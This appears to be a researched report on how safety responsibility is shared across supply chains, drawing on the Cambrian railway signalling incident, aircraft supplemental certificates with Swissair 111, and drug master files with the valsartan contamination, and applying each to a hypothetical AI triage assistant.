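The Cambrian line runs from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast. In 2011 it became the British pilot site for a European signalling system that needs no signals beside the track. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which the driver reads on a screen. Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi, supplied the equipment. Network Rail owned the line and employed the signallers, and Lloyd's Register Rail was the independent safety assessor.

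Signallers entered temporary speed restrictions into a separate system called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre. The centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, usually because of a situation its programmers had not foreseen. Each restart erased the restrictions from the centre's memory, so GEST had to send them again. Before letting trains move, the signallers compared GEST's screen with a printed list.

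Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October 2017 the radio block centre restarted, but GEST did not resend the restrictions. Its screen nevertheless showed all seven as in force, so the signallers allowed traffic to resume. Three trains ran over the line the next morning without their drivers reporting a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the information on his screen. Nobody was hurt, but the restriction was there to give people using a level crossing enough warning of approaching trains.

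RAIB found that one part of the GEST software both sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the signallers' screen. When this part stopped, the screen kept showing the information from before the restart. A corrupted database was the probable cause, but RAIB could not confirm this because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service. Neither Network Rail nor Ansaldo STS had given them guidance on what to save.

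#### What each party assumed

European rules grade safety functions by "safety integrity level", from 1 to 4. The signalling had to reach level 4, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Ansaldo STS had designed GEST only to level 2 and intended the signallers' check to make up the difference. That check could work only if the screen was still correct when the upload failed.

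As an example with invented figures, suppose GEST fails to resend the restrictions after one restart in 1,000, and the signallers overlook one such failure in 100. Trains will then run without the restrictions after one restart in 100,000, or about once in 9,000 years at 11 restarts a year. But if the fault that stops the upload also freezes the screen, the signallers will miss every failure, however careful they are. Trains will then run without the restrictions after one restart in 1,000, or about once in 90 years.

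| Party | What it relied on | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ansaldo STS's designers | The signallers' check would reveal a failed upload | One software fault could affect both the upload and the screen |
| Ansaldo STS's software team | The written requirements | The screen needed its own route for data, which the requirements did not mention |
| Lloyd's Register Rail | A French railway's review of an earlier design | The French design was still changing |
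| Network Rail | The supplier's documents and outside experts | It had not asked those experts to examine GEST's requirements critically |
| Signallers | Green flags on the screen | The screen could be out of date |

The signallers did the check that Ansaldo STS had asked for, so the railway met the company's condition of use. The condition was inadequate because it depended on a property of Ansaldo STS's software that the company had not established. A customer given such a condition therefore needs to ask what the check relies on, as well as whether its staff will carry it out.

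The triage assistant could fail in the same way. A busy nurse might check its rating against the same model's summary of the notes. If the model overlooked a mention of chest pain, the rating and the summary would both be wrong, and they would agree.

#### Why the assurance process missed it

Ansaldo STS's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the software. The requirements did not state that the screen and the upload needed separate routes for their data, and RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know this. The hazard analysis required the screen always to match the data in the radio block centre. However, the test meant to confirm this did not cover a failure of the software that the screen and the upload shared.

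A generic product safety case for GEST might have exposed the problem, but Ansaldo STS never wrote one. The company had adapted GEST from software for a Spanish high-speed line, for use on both a new French high-speed line and the Cambrian line. The Cambrian safety case relied on the French project's documents and an analysis of the differences between the two versions. SNCF, the French state railway company, had not asked for a product safety case.

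Lloyd's Register Rail raised a comment in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo STS responded with SNCF's review of a safety document for the entire French signalling system. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted the review and closed the comment. If it had left the comment open, Network Rail's review panel would have seen more clearly how far the process had departed from the standard, and might have asked for more evidence.

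On the French line, track maintenance staff entered the speed restrictions from a different site, so signallers would have needed their help after every restart. To avoid this, the project then moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. The change also unintentionally removed the danger that later appeared in Wales. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change on the Cambrian line, but thought it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

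Network Rail had countersigned a safety report that relied on the French product without mentioning that the product's design was unfinished. RAIB concluded that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to review GEST's detailed requirements rigorously. In the nuclear regulator's terms, it was not yet an "intelligent customer" for this kind of software.

Hitachi told RAIB that a product safety case for GEST would have been impossible because GEST used commercially available hardware and software. RAIB still found that the documents Ansaldo STS had supplied were an inadequate substitute. Hitachi's objection matters for AI because application builders also assemble products from general-purpose parts. If nobody can write a safety case for such a part, whoever writes the larger case has to find the missing evidence or design the system so it does not depend on that part.

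After the incident, Network Rail's staff had to re-enter all the restrictions by hand after each restart and run a test train. Later they used a separate data logger to check that GEST had sent the restrictions. RAIB made five recommendations. ORR had closed the recommendation on Network Rail's role as a client by March 2023 (Stewart, 2023, *RAIB Report*). It had closed the recommendation that Hitachi provide a technical fix by March 2024, more than six years after the incident (Stewart, 2024, *RAIB Report*).

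### Modular safety cases

A railway is a system of systems, in which different organisations build and run the parts and change them at different times. A single safety case for the whole railway would be hard to write and soon out of date. Modular safety cases divide the argument into modules, usually one for each part. Each module lists its claims, the conditions under which they hold, and what other modules must establish. Engineers developed the approach partly for aircraft computers that run many programs, so that they could replace one program without rewriting the whole argument.

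A safety case contract links the modules. It is a record that matches a claim one module needs with the claim and evidence another module provides, and it need not be a commercial contract. For the Cambrian line, it could have looked like this:

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim the signalling module needs | The signallers' screen shows which restrictions the radio block centre holds, even after a failed upload |
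| Evidence the GEST module must provide | Analysis and tests showing that no single fault can stop the upload and leave the screen wrong |
| Condition both modules accept | Signallers compare the screen with an up-to-date printed list before letting trains move |

Ansaldo STS could not have supplied this evidence without changing GEST, so a contract would probably have exposed the flaw. A contract would also have made later changes easier to assess, because a new version of GEST would not require a review of the whole signalling argument if it still met the contract and introduced no new hazards.

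However, a module is hard to write before knowing how customers will use the part. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor for cars. One customer may fit a motor to each wheel, another may use one for the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and a third may drive only the rear wheels. In their experience, analysing all these possibilities is more complex than analysing one actual car. The supplier of a general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses to consider.

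A further objection is that some hazards don't belong to any one module. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine that bursts and throws out debris, which may cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. This could happen even if the makers of the engine, the hydraulics and the fuel system had all met their contracts with one another, because the danger comes partly from how the lines are laid out in the aircraft. A flood that disables several supposedly independent systems poses a similar problem.

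Defenders of modular cases can answer that there should also be a module for the whole system, covering its layout, shared causes of failure and interactions between its parts. This is a good answer if someone has the duty to write that module and enough access to do it well. An aircraft manufacturer can write one because it decides how the parts fit together. On the railway, the proposer of a change must consider how it fits into the wider system, but the proposer's role is limited to that change.

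In the triage chain, the application builder could agree safety case contracts with the firms that supply and fine-tune its model. But it may have no relationship with the maker of the hospital's record system, and that system might cut off long notes before the assistant reads them. The hospital buys both products, so it is best placed to make their suppliers test them together.

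## Aircraft certificates: separate approvals for the designer, the modifier and the airline

An airliner may stay in service for 30 years, and in that time companies other than its manufacturer often fit new seats, satellite aerials or cargo doors. Aviation regulators separately approve the original design, each major alteration and the airline's operation, and every approval has a named holder with continuing duties. The modifier's approval is the most relevant to AI, because the offshore and railway rules have no close equivalent for a firm that alters another company's finished product.

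In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants all three approvals under Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the EU, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency approves designs and alterations under very similar rules, while national authorities usually approve the airlines.

### The type certificate

A type certificate approves a design. The manufacturer submits drawings, calculations and test results to show that the design meets the airworthiness requirements for its class. For large airliners, these requirements are in Part 25 of the US rules and a similar EU specification, CS-25. They include rules on structural strength, fire protection and the effects of system failures. The manufacturer normally has to meet the requirements in force on the day it applied, so it knows the standard in advance. If the design has a novel feature that the requirements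 do not cover, the regulator writes special conditions for it.

The manufacturer does not have to repeat this work for every aircraft it builds. Each aircraft receives an airworthiness certificate if it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

The type certificate holder must report dangerous failures and defects to the regulator within 24 hours of identifying them under US rules, or 72 hours under EU rules. It must also give owners instructions for maintaining the aircraft. If the regulator finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the type may share, it issues an airworthiness directive, an order that binds everyone who operates those aircraft. The manufacturer may then have to design a fix and make it available to operators.

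### Minor changes, major changes and new designs

Section 21.93 of the US rules and point 21.A.91 of the EU rules define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. New seat covers that weigh the same as the old ones and pass the same fire tests would probably be minor, while an entertainment system that draws power from the aircraft is likely to be major.

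The FAA (2009) told applicants in draft guidance to classify their own changes as major or minor, so the modifier makes the first judgement. The US rules do not define the "appreciable" effect that makes a change major. The trade magazine Avionics News (2015) cited a dictionary that defines the word as capable of being perceived or measured. By that definition, even a small effect makes a change major if someone can measure it.

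A change needs a new type certificate only if it is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again. There is no fixed percentage or weight limit, and the threshold is high in practice. Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, flies under an amended version of the type certificate first issued for the 737 in 1967.

Below that threshold, the regulator must still decide whether a changed aircraft may keep to the old requirements. The FAA tightened its approach in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), because manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and making repeated changes to old ones. A major change must now generally meet current requirements, with exceptions for changes that are not "significant" and for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect. Regulators consider earlier changes when they judge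 significance, which makes it harder to avoid current requirements by redesigning an aircraft in small steps. A change automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

### The supplemental type certificate

A firm that does not hold the type certificate must obtain a supplemental type certificate before it makes a major change. The US rules (eCFR, *Supplemental Type Certificates*) require the applicant to show that the altered product meets the applicable requirements, not only that the added equipment is safe on its own.

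The supplemental certificate legally consists of the original type certificate and the approval of the change. The modifier can therefore rely on the manufacturer's evidence wherever the change leaves it valid. A firm that mounts a satellite aerial on an aircraft's roof must show that the fuselage is still strong enough with a hole in it and that the aircraft can safely power the aerial, but it does not have to test the engines again.

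The modifier then has continuing duties like the manufacturer's, including reporting defects and providing maintenance instructions for what it changed. US rules require it to give written permission to anyone it lets use its certificate.

The EU also requires the applicant to state whether it prepared the evidence alone or by arrangement with the owner of the original certification data. If there is an arrangement, the manufacturer must confirm that it has no technical objection and agree to help with the continuing duties. Without an arrangement, the applicant can still apply using its own evidence, so the manufacturer has no general veto.

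### The airline's approval

An airline needs an air carrier certificate in the US or an air operator certificate in the EU. It must show that it has suitable managers, trained crews, operating manuals and a maintenance programme for the aircraft and routes it plans to use.

An airline can rely on the certified design, but it must show that it can operate the aircraft. US rules ordinarily require 100 hours of proving flights before an aircraft type first enters airline service. Each airline must also fly at least 50 hours for every kind of operation it intends to conduct with that type, unless the FAA agrees otherwise.

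The airline remains primarily responsible for the condition of its aircraft even if it pays another company to maintain them. It must report defects, keep the aircraft maintained and carry out airworthiness directives, so the regulator hears about problems from the airline as well as from the designer and the modifier.

### The entertainment system on Swissair 111

Swissair Flight 111, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998. About 53 minutes later the pilots smelled something unusual. A fire was spreading above the ceiling, but they attributed the smell to the air conditioning. About 20 minutes later the aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board.

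According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, the fire most likely began when an electrical arc above the ceiling near the back of the cockpit ignited the flammable covering of nearby insulation blankets. Certification standards had wrongly allowed this covering. Investigators found arc damage on a cable from the passenger entertainment system and concluded that this arc was probably associated with the start of the fire. But at least one other wire, from either the entertainment system or the aircraft itself, was probably also involved, so the Board could not conclude that the known arc had started the fire.

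The investigators also found a fault in how the entertainment system was powered. The MD-11's designers had intended non-essential cabin equipment to run from "cabin buses", power lines that the pilots could turn off with one switch. Turning off the cabin buses was the first step in Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin, because it helped the crew check whether cabin equipment was the source. The entertainment system took most of its power from a different line, so the switch did not turn it off, and the pilots probably did not know this.

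The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* calls the arrangement a latent unsafe condition, but the investigators found no link between it and the start or spread of the fire. The pilots turned off the cabin buses 13 minutes after the first smell, when the fire was already burning.

#### Who was supposed to check the power supply

Interactive Flight Technologies, which had a background in networked gaming machines, sold the system to Swissair. It offered free installation in return for a share of the gambling revenue. SR Technics, Swissair's maintenance company, had objected to an earlier proposal because of the system's weight and power demand.

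Interactive hired Hollingsead International to design and carry out the installation. Hollingsead hired Santa Barbara Aerospace to certify it. The FAA had authorised Santa Barbara to issue supplemental certificates on its behalf, and Santa Barbara became the legal holder of the certificate for this installation.

The contract between Interactive and Hollingsead left Swissair to define how the system would connect to the aircraft's power. Both companies said they had expected Swissair to supply this information, but Swissair's specification did not mention it. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Associated links (A98H0003)*, a background document to the investigation, there is no record that either company specifically asked for it. Swissair thought it was approving the system's functions, but Interactive thought the approval also covered the connection to the aircraft.

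Hollingsead first planned to use the cabin buses, and noted in an early draft of its electrical analysis that crews turned them off in emergencies. The buses could not supply a system for all 257 seats, so Hollingsead moved four of the six power units to the other line. It did not consider how this would affect the emergency checklist. A relay linked to the pilots' switch would have solved the problem, and an approved flight manual supplement telling the pilots how to shut the system down might have solved it too.

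Santa Barbara's notice to the FAA called the system "non-essential, non-required" and reported no changes to the pilots' panels. Santa Barbara did not amend the notice when Hollingsead moved the power supply or put circuit breakers in the cockpit, although the FAA relied on Santa Barbara to report such changes. Part of the notice mistakenly described a telephone installation, and neither Santa Barbara nor the FAA caught the error.

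Because the system was labelled "non-essential", Santa Barbara could also rely on engineering judgement and past experience in the safety analysis. The relevant US rule, section 25.1309, tended to focus attention on what would happen if a system failed, and an entertainment system can usually fail without endangering anyone. But Swissair's system could undermine the smoke checklist while working as designed, and the tests for radio interference and system failures would not have revealed that.

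In its electrical analysis, Hollingsead made it a condition of use that the customer add the new loads to the manufacturer's original analysis for the whole aircraft. But Hollingsead never sent its own analysis to SR Technics, which should have had it before returning the aircraft to service. SR Technics noticed that it was missing only after the crash.

Swissair's specification had also required a lockable master switch in the cabin. Interactive preferred software control, and it faced a financial penalty whenever passengers could not use the system. Santa Barbara worried that the missing switch might hinder certification but recorded no further action. Swissair's operations staff insisted on a way to shut the system down from the cockpit, and the companies gave them a circuit breaker. In early 1998 they agreed to add a proper switch, but had not finished the work when the aircraft crashed.

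The FAA had audited Santa Barbara in March 1996, a few months before this project. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Supporting technical information A98H0003*, the auditors reviewed 19 of Santa Barbara's supplemental certificates and recorded a rule violation or other observation on every one, though they considered none a particular threat to flight safety. Santa Barbara replied to one observation by arguing that typical "non-essential" electronics did not affect the aircraft's operation. The FAA accepted the reply in May 1997, when Swissair was already flying with the entertainment system.

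### What regulators changed

The FAA's first review after the crash repeated the original error. In October 1998, four specialists spent about four hours on the certification documents and concluded that the system was on a cabin bus and complied with the rules. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reports that the FAA corrected this three weeks later and began a longer review. By then, Swissair had disabled the system.

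The FAA eventually withdrew the certificate, and an airworthiness directive barred its use from October 1999. By then, Santa Barbara had surrendered its authority to certify alterations, CBS News reported. The FAA also examined other companies' entertainment systems and issued 18 more directives after finding that some systems could remain powered despite the crew's procedures.

In 2000 the FAA issued new guidance against connecting entertainment systems to power lines that also supplied equipment needed for safe flight and landing. The guidance called for a way to cut the power that did not depend only on circuit breakers, and it made the applicant for the supplemental certificate accountable for the whole system, including the equipment in the seats. A firm that certified alterations for the FAA now had to specify who would design and install them and how it would manage that work, according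 to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada wanted regulators to require some quantitative analysis of how every system added under a supplemental certificate fits in with the aircraft's approved procedures. Transport Canada, the regulator, replied that the existing rules were adequate and that some installations did not need such an analysis. The Board's *TSB Recommendation A03-04* records that the Board closed the file in 2020 with the rating "Satisfactory in Part", though it still thought relying on qualitative judgement could leave some risk.

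Transport Canada had a point, at least about this fault. Someone could have found it by comparing the wiring plan with the smoke checklist, without calculating any probabilities. A rule requiring that comparison would probably have helped more than a general demand for numbers.

### Three approvals for an AI product

In the triage chain, the scheme could work as follows:

| Aviation approval | Holder in the triage chain | What it would show | What it could reuse |
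|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Model provider | The model meets stated requirements within stated limits | Evidence on earlier versions that still applies |
| Supplemental certificate | Fine-tuning firm, then application builder | The altered model or product still meets the requirements | The provider's evidence on anything the change leaves intact |
| Operating approval | Hospital | Its staff, training and procedures suit the assistant | The upstream approvals |

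The triage assistant would need two supplemental approvals, one on top of the other. This is common in aviation. The entertainment system was one of four such alterations Swissair was making to its MD-11s at the time. Each modifier would have to check for conflicts with both the other's work and the provider's.

Suppose another company adds a dictation tool to the triage assistant and connects it directly to the model, bypassing the builder's software. If the hospital turned off the assistant after a series of bad ratings, the dictation tool might go on suggesting ratings to nurses. Testing the tool's transcription accuracy would not reveal this, so the company would have to test the hospital's shutdown procedure with the tool installed.

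In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to adopt the kind of documentation and outside checking that aviation requires for software, partly to make liability clearer. They report that some writers think the controls used in dangerous industries need only minor adjustments for AI. Others have found that hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in machine learning, but need continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Kierans and colleagues favour a separate legal tool for each kind of harm. If continuous monitoring is necessary, the three approvals would need stronger continuing duties in AI than in aviation.

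#### Whether the change has a clear baseline

An aircraft modifier works from a known design and fixed requirements, so it can often show that a new aerial does not affect the engines. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are also an exact record, but nobody can tell from them which behaviours a change will leave unaffected. The fine-tuning firm would therefore have to repeat many of the provider's tests, not only those of the model's refusals. An application builder that only adds a screen could reuse more of the provider's test results.

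AI regulators would also need a way to separate minor changes from major ones. Computing is easy to measure, and EU guidelines treat using a third as much of it as the original training did as a rough sign that a modifier has taken on a provider's duties. But the amount of work in a change is a poor guide to its effect. Moving the entertainment system to another power line was a small part of the installation, yet it made the first step of an emergency procedure ineffective. Aviation's test of appreciable effect fits the purpose better, but it depends on having requirements to measure the effect against, and general-purpose models have no settled equivalent of Part 25.

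#### Whether the modifier can get the design data

A company that alters an aircraft can buy data from the manufacturer or inspect and measure the aircraft, but it may still not understand the design. Hollingsead's staff reportedly had no specific knowledge of the MD-11's electrical system. In October 1997, after Hollingsead had fitted the system to the aircraft that later crashed, Santa Barbara approved the first version of the electrical analysis that referred to the aircraft's actual loads. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also reports that the FAA found other modifiers who were unaware of the wiring standards behind the original design. Some had put a power wire in a bundle that the manufacturer had been required to isolate from other systems.

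A fine-tuning firm has fewer ways to get the information it needs. If it trains the model through the provider's online service, it usually cannot examine the weights. If the provider has published the weights, the firm can inspect them but cannot reconstruct the training data or the provider's safety tests from them. The firm can test the model's behaviour, though it may not know which weaknesses to look for.

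The EU's rule on arrangements between aircraft modifiers and manufacturers could be useful for AI. A model provider could confirm that it had no technical objection to a planned change and agree to report later problems to the modifier. However, an aircraft modifier can often produce its own evidence if the manufacturer refuses to help. A fine-tuning firm would struggle to do this, so the provider could keep out competitors by refusing to help. An AI version of the rule would have to require the provider to disclose certain evidence, or at least to give reasons for an objection.

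#### Whether one regulator sees everything

The FAA can examine the design, the alteration and the airline when all three are American. But the Swiss aviation authority was responsible for Swissair, and the FAA had delegated the supplemental certificate to Santa Barbara. The Swiss authority accepted the American certificate without formally validating the system and did not directly oversee the installation. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the FAA's process had not ensured that Santa Barbara employed people who knew the aircraft well enough to assess the power connection.

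Oversight of the triage chain would probably be more fragmented. A medical device regulator might examine the assistant and a health inspectorate might examine the hospital, but neither is responsible for approving the general-purpose model. They could share their files, as the American and Swiss authorities could have done. Someone would still need to have the duty of comparing the approvals, and enough technical knowledge to notice that a fine-tuned model no longer met a condition that the hospital's procedures relied on.

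## Drug and device master files: showing secrets to the regulator but not to the customer

An aircraft modifier that cannot get the manufacturer's data has to produce its own, but drug companies have another option. A company that sells a medicine often buys the active ingredient, the substance that has the medical effect, from a specialist supplier. The company must show that the medicine is safe, which depends partly on how the supplier makes the ingredient, because different reactions leave different impurities. But the supplier may refuse to reveal its process for fear that the customer will copy it. Regulators therefore let the supplier send them the details in a confidential document called a master file, which the customer cites without reading.

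### How the American drug file works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the scheme under section 314.420 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Letters of Authorization*, a presentation for FDA (Johnson, 2026), points out that no law requires a supplier to file.

1. **Filing.** The supplier, called the holder, sends FDA details of its process, factory and quality controls. FDA's *Drug Master Files Guidelines* explain that the agency neither approves nor disapproves the file.
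2. **Authorising a customer.** The holder sends FDA a letter of authorisation, which names the customer and the information it may cite. The customer puts a copy in its own application. Without a letter, FDA cannot consult the file.
3. **Review.** FDA normally examines the technical contents only when a customer's application refers to them. An exception, which Oehlers describes in *FDA Releases Final Guidance on the Review of Drug Master Files*, allows FDA to assess some ingredient files shortly before a generic drug application arrives.
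4. **Deficiency letters.** If the reviewers find a problem, they write to the holder with the details. They tell the customer that the file is deficient and identify the general subject, but no more. The customer has to wait for the holder to fix it.
5. **Changes.** A holder that changes the information must amend the file and notify, in writing, every customer authorised to cite it. The customer has its own duty to tell FDA about changes to the conditions in its approved application, under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. For a major manufacturing change, it needs FDA's approval before it sells medicine made in the new way.

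The drug company remains responsible for the medicine, but it may learn that the supplier has changed a chemical reaction without learning enough to judge whether the change is dangerous.

### Europe's open and restricted parts

European regulators divide the file in two. The applicant's part, or open part, goes to the drug company and includes an outline of the process, the likely impurities and the tests for them. The restricted part contains the detailed conditions of each manufacturing step, and only the regulator sees it. In Britain, the drug company submits the open part with a letter of access, and the supplier sends both parts to the regulator unless it has already done so, according to MHRA's *Handling of Active Substance Master Files and Certificates of Suitability*.

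The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Active Substance Master File Procedure* gives the procedure two aims, protecting the supplier's know-how and letting the drug company take "full responsibility" for the medicine and the quality of its ingredient. The open part of the file is an attempt to reconcile them, since the company needs to know something about the ingredient to take responsibility for it.

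FDA has a similar scheme for medical devices. A device master file can describe a component, a factory or a process, such as a sterilisation method that many manufacturers use. Once FDA has cleared or approved a device that relies on a file, the holder cannot withdraw its authorisation to use the file (Vanderbilt, 2024), so the customer does not lose its evidence later.

### The contaminated blood pressure medicine

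In July 2018 regulators in Europe and the United States began recalling valsartan, a common blood pressure medicine. The active ingredient from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese supplier, contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Many companies had bought from Huahai, so its mistake affected medicines sold under many names. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated medicine every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them over their lifetimes.

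Huahai had approved a new manufacturing process in November 2011 to raise its yield and lower its costs, according to PharmaCompass' *Valsartan may have been contaminated since 2011* (2018). The process used the solvent dimethylformamide, which can contain traces of dimethylamine. Huahai also used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. In acid, nitrite and dimethylamine can combine to form NDMA.

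#### Who had assessed the change

Huahai had the duty to assess its own change. FDA concluded that the company had not properly considered whether the new process could create impurities that damage DNA, or whether it needed new tests to find them, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Hits Valsartan Manufacturer Warning Letter*. FDA's inspectors also found that Huahai did not always formally assess the risks before making critical changes. Huahai assessed the risks of the new process in July and August 2018, after the problem came to light, but European inspectors found even that assessment unsatisfactory, according to RAPS's *EMA/EDQM Find Major Deviations*.

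Huahai replied that it had followed current industry practice. FDA rejected this excuse. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* points out that the rejection was inconsistent with what FDA's leaders had said in August 2018, that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in the process. FDA had inspected Huahai's plants in 2016 and 2017 and criticised its cleaning, contamination procedures and control of laboratory instruments, but had not discovered the NDMA.

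FDA was probably right that the supplier should have studied the chemistry of its own process more carefully. But the agency's earlier statement shows that a regulator with the full recipe in a confidential filing can still miss a danger if its reviewers do not think of the reaction that causes it.

#### What the customers knew

The published inspection findings do not show what Huahai told its customers about the new process. American rules required Huahai to give written notice of a change to any company that already cited its file, but not to disclose the confidential details. A customer could have foreseen the NDMA only if it knew about both the solvent and the nitrite and realised that they could react.

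#### Why routine tests missed it

Laboratories usually test an ingredient for the impurities they expect, and nobody expected NDMA. The quantities were also too small for an ordinary purity test. International guidelines generally require manufacturers to report an impurity once it exceeds 0.05% of an ingredient like valsartan. In a 320 mg tablet, that is 160 micrograms, more than 1,600 times the 0.096 micrograms a day that FDA set as the acceptable intake of NDMA. Some of the 320 mg tablets FDA tested contained about 16 micrograms, roughly 170 times the acceptable daily intake but a tenth of the reporting threshold.

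In June 2018 a customer complained to Huahai about an unexplained signal in a test for leftover solvents, which turned out to be NDMA. Huahai investigated and concluded that only one of its processes had caused the contamination. FDA then found NDMA in valsartan from another Huahai process, which did not use dimethylformamide.

The customer's test was a useful independent check, but it was designed to find something else, and it came more than six years after the change. In 2019 the European Medicines Agency asked companies selling medicines with chemically made ingredients to review all those medicines for NDMA and related substances. The companies still had to rely on their suppliers for much of the information about the chemistry.

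### A master file for the model inside a medical device

In August 2026 FDA suggested using master files for AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that produce text, images or other content. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers for the approaches it describes.

Under the proposal, a model provider could voluntarily send FDA a "Foundation Model Device Master File". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what it might contain:

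- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- known limitations and ways in which the model fails
- results on healthcare tests, including results for different groups of patients
- safeguards, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

With the provider's permission, device makers could cite the file in their own applications. FDA would not clear the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective.

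The idea has several precedents. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, suggests in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that FDA had been considering it for some time. Minutes of a 2024 meeting between the firm and FDA mention master files as an option for a model inside another company's device. The law firm Covington has proposed a "model master file" for drug companies that use another company's AI model to produce evidence about a medicine. FDA's drug centre had also issued draft guidance allowing master files for software that several drug-device combinations share, as Citeline's *FDA's Drug Center Permits Some Combo Product Software* reports.

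FDA has received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but formal policy could take months or years. FDA also has little experience with generative AI devices. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any, but Innolitics reports that it cleared one, made by UpDoc, in December 2025. The two sources may be using different definitions, because Innolitics describes UpDoc's device as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

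#### Filing for the triage assistant

If the triage assistant counted as a medical device, the application builder would apply to FDA. The model provider could file its evidence on the original model, and the fine-tuning firm could file its training methods and test results. The fine-tuning firm's file could refer to the provider's, since one drug master file can already support another. The builder would cite both files and add its own tests of the finished assistant.

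This would spare the provider from negotiating disclosure with every customer, and FDA could examine the same evidence once for many products. It might also make the provider more open about failures. A provider has good reason not to publish prompts that defeat its safeguards, but it could show them to a regulator.

### What would have to be in place

Master files depend on a competent reviewer. FDA's reviewers have long experience with chemical manufacturing, and they still did not foresee the NDMA contamination. Reviewers of AI models would have less to go on, because even a full account of a model's training does not show how the model will behave. They would probably need to test the model themselves. Outside medicine, there is often no regulator to review the file. A law firm that buys a chatbot does not apply to anyone for approval, so a review that starts only when a customer applies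 would never happen.

A master file for an AI model would have to cover an exact version, which the provider would have to keep available for as long as devices relied on it. A chemical supplier can specify a reaction by its ingredients, temperatures and times, but a model's name is less precise. *Foundation Model Versioning*, from the financial technology industry group FINOS, explains that hidden instructions, hardware and default settings can all alter a model's answers. The file would have to record these as well as the model's weights.

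The duty to notify customers of changes in writing would carry over easily, but a device maker would need the notice early enough to test the new version before patients encountered it. FDA has asked for comments on this problem and is considering approaches that range from having the device maker document a change internally to requiring FDA's authorisation beforehand, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

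An ingredient supplier submits a master file because its customers are drug companies, which cannot easily buy from a supplier that won't. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared the AI proposal to a master file from a maker of gel capsules. But providers of general-purpose models do not depend on device makers the way a capsule maker depends on drug companies. Innolitics notes that FDA itself refers to providers' "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics hopes that providers will compete for medical customers by being more open. Small providers may do so, but the largest seem less likely to.

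Legislators could instead make disclosure compulsory. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed FDA-style oversight of foundation models in general, including wide access to developers' information. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, a bill introduced in the US Congress in March 2026, would require developers to publish some information about their models and give more sensitive details only to the Federal Trade Commission. The EU AI Act relies partly on written agreements under which suppliers share information directly with the maker of a high-risk system.

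### Arguing from evidence the customer has not seen

Even a well-run master file would leave a gap in the builder's safety case. In an invented example, the fine-tuning firm's file shows that the model underrates 1.5% of urgent patients under 80 and 6.5% of those aged 80 or over. One in ten urgent patients in the firm's test records was 80 or over, so the overall rate was 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 6.5% = 2%. The firm tells the builder only the overall rate.

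A hospital near several care homes then buys the assistant. Four in ten of its urgent patients are 80 or over, so the assistant's error rate there is 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 6.5% = 3.5%. If nurses catch nine in ten of the errors, 3.5 urgent patients in 1,000 will still end up in the wrong queue, which is above the limit of three. Neither FDA nor the hospital can do this calculation, because FDA has the results for each age group but doesn't know the ages of this hospital's patients, and the hospital hasn't seen the results.

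A European-style open part would help here. The fine-tuning firm could tell the builder and the hospital how the model performs for each age group while keeping its training methods secret. The hospital could then arrange a second check for its oldest patients. In general, a model provider could reasonably keep its methods confidential, but it should have to disclose any known failure that affects how customers can safely use the model. Disclosure would not help with failures the provider had not recognised. Huahai could not have listed NDMA in an open part if it did not know the NDMA was there.

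The builder can also test the finished assistant, and FDA would require it to. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the manufacturer must evaluate the device itself, not just the model inside it. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for these devices, arguing that their makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is stronger when the device maker also trained the model, because a builder that has only cited someone else's file may know little more than the hospital about why the model fails.

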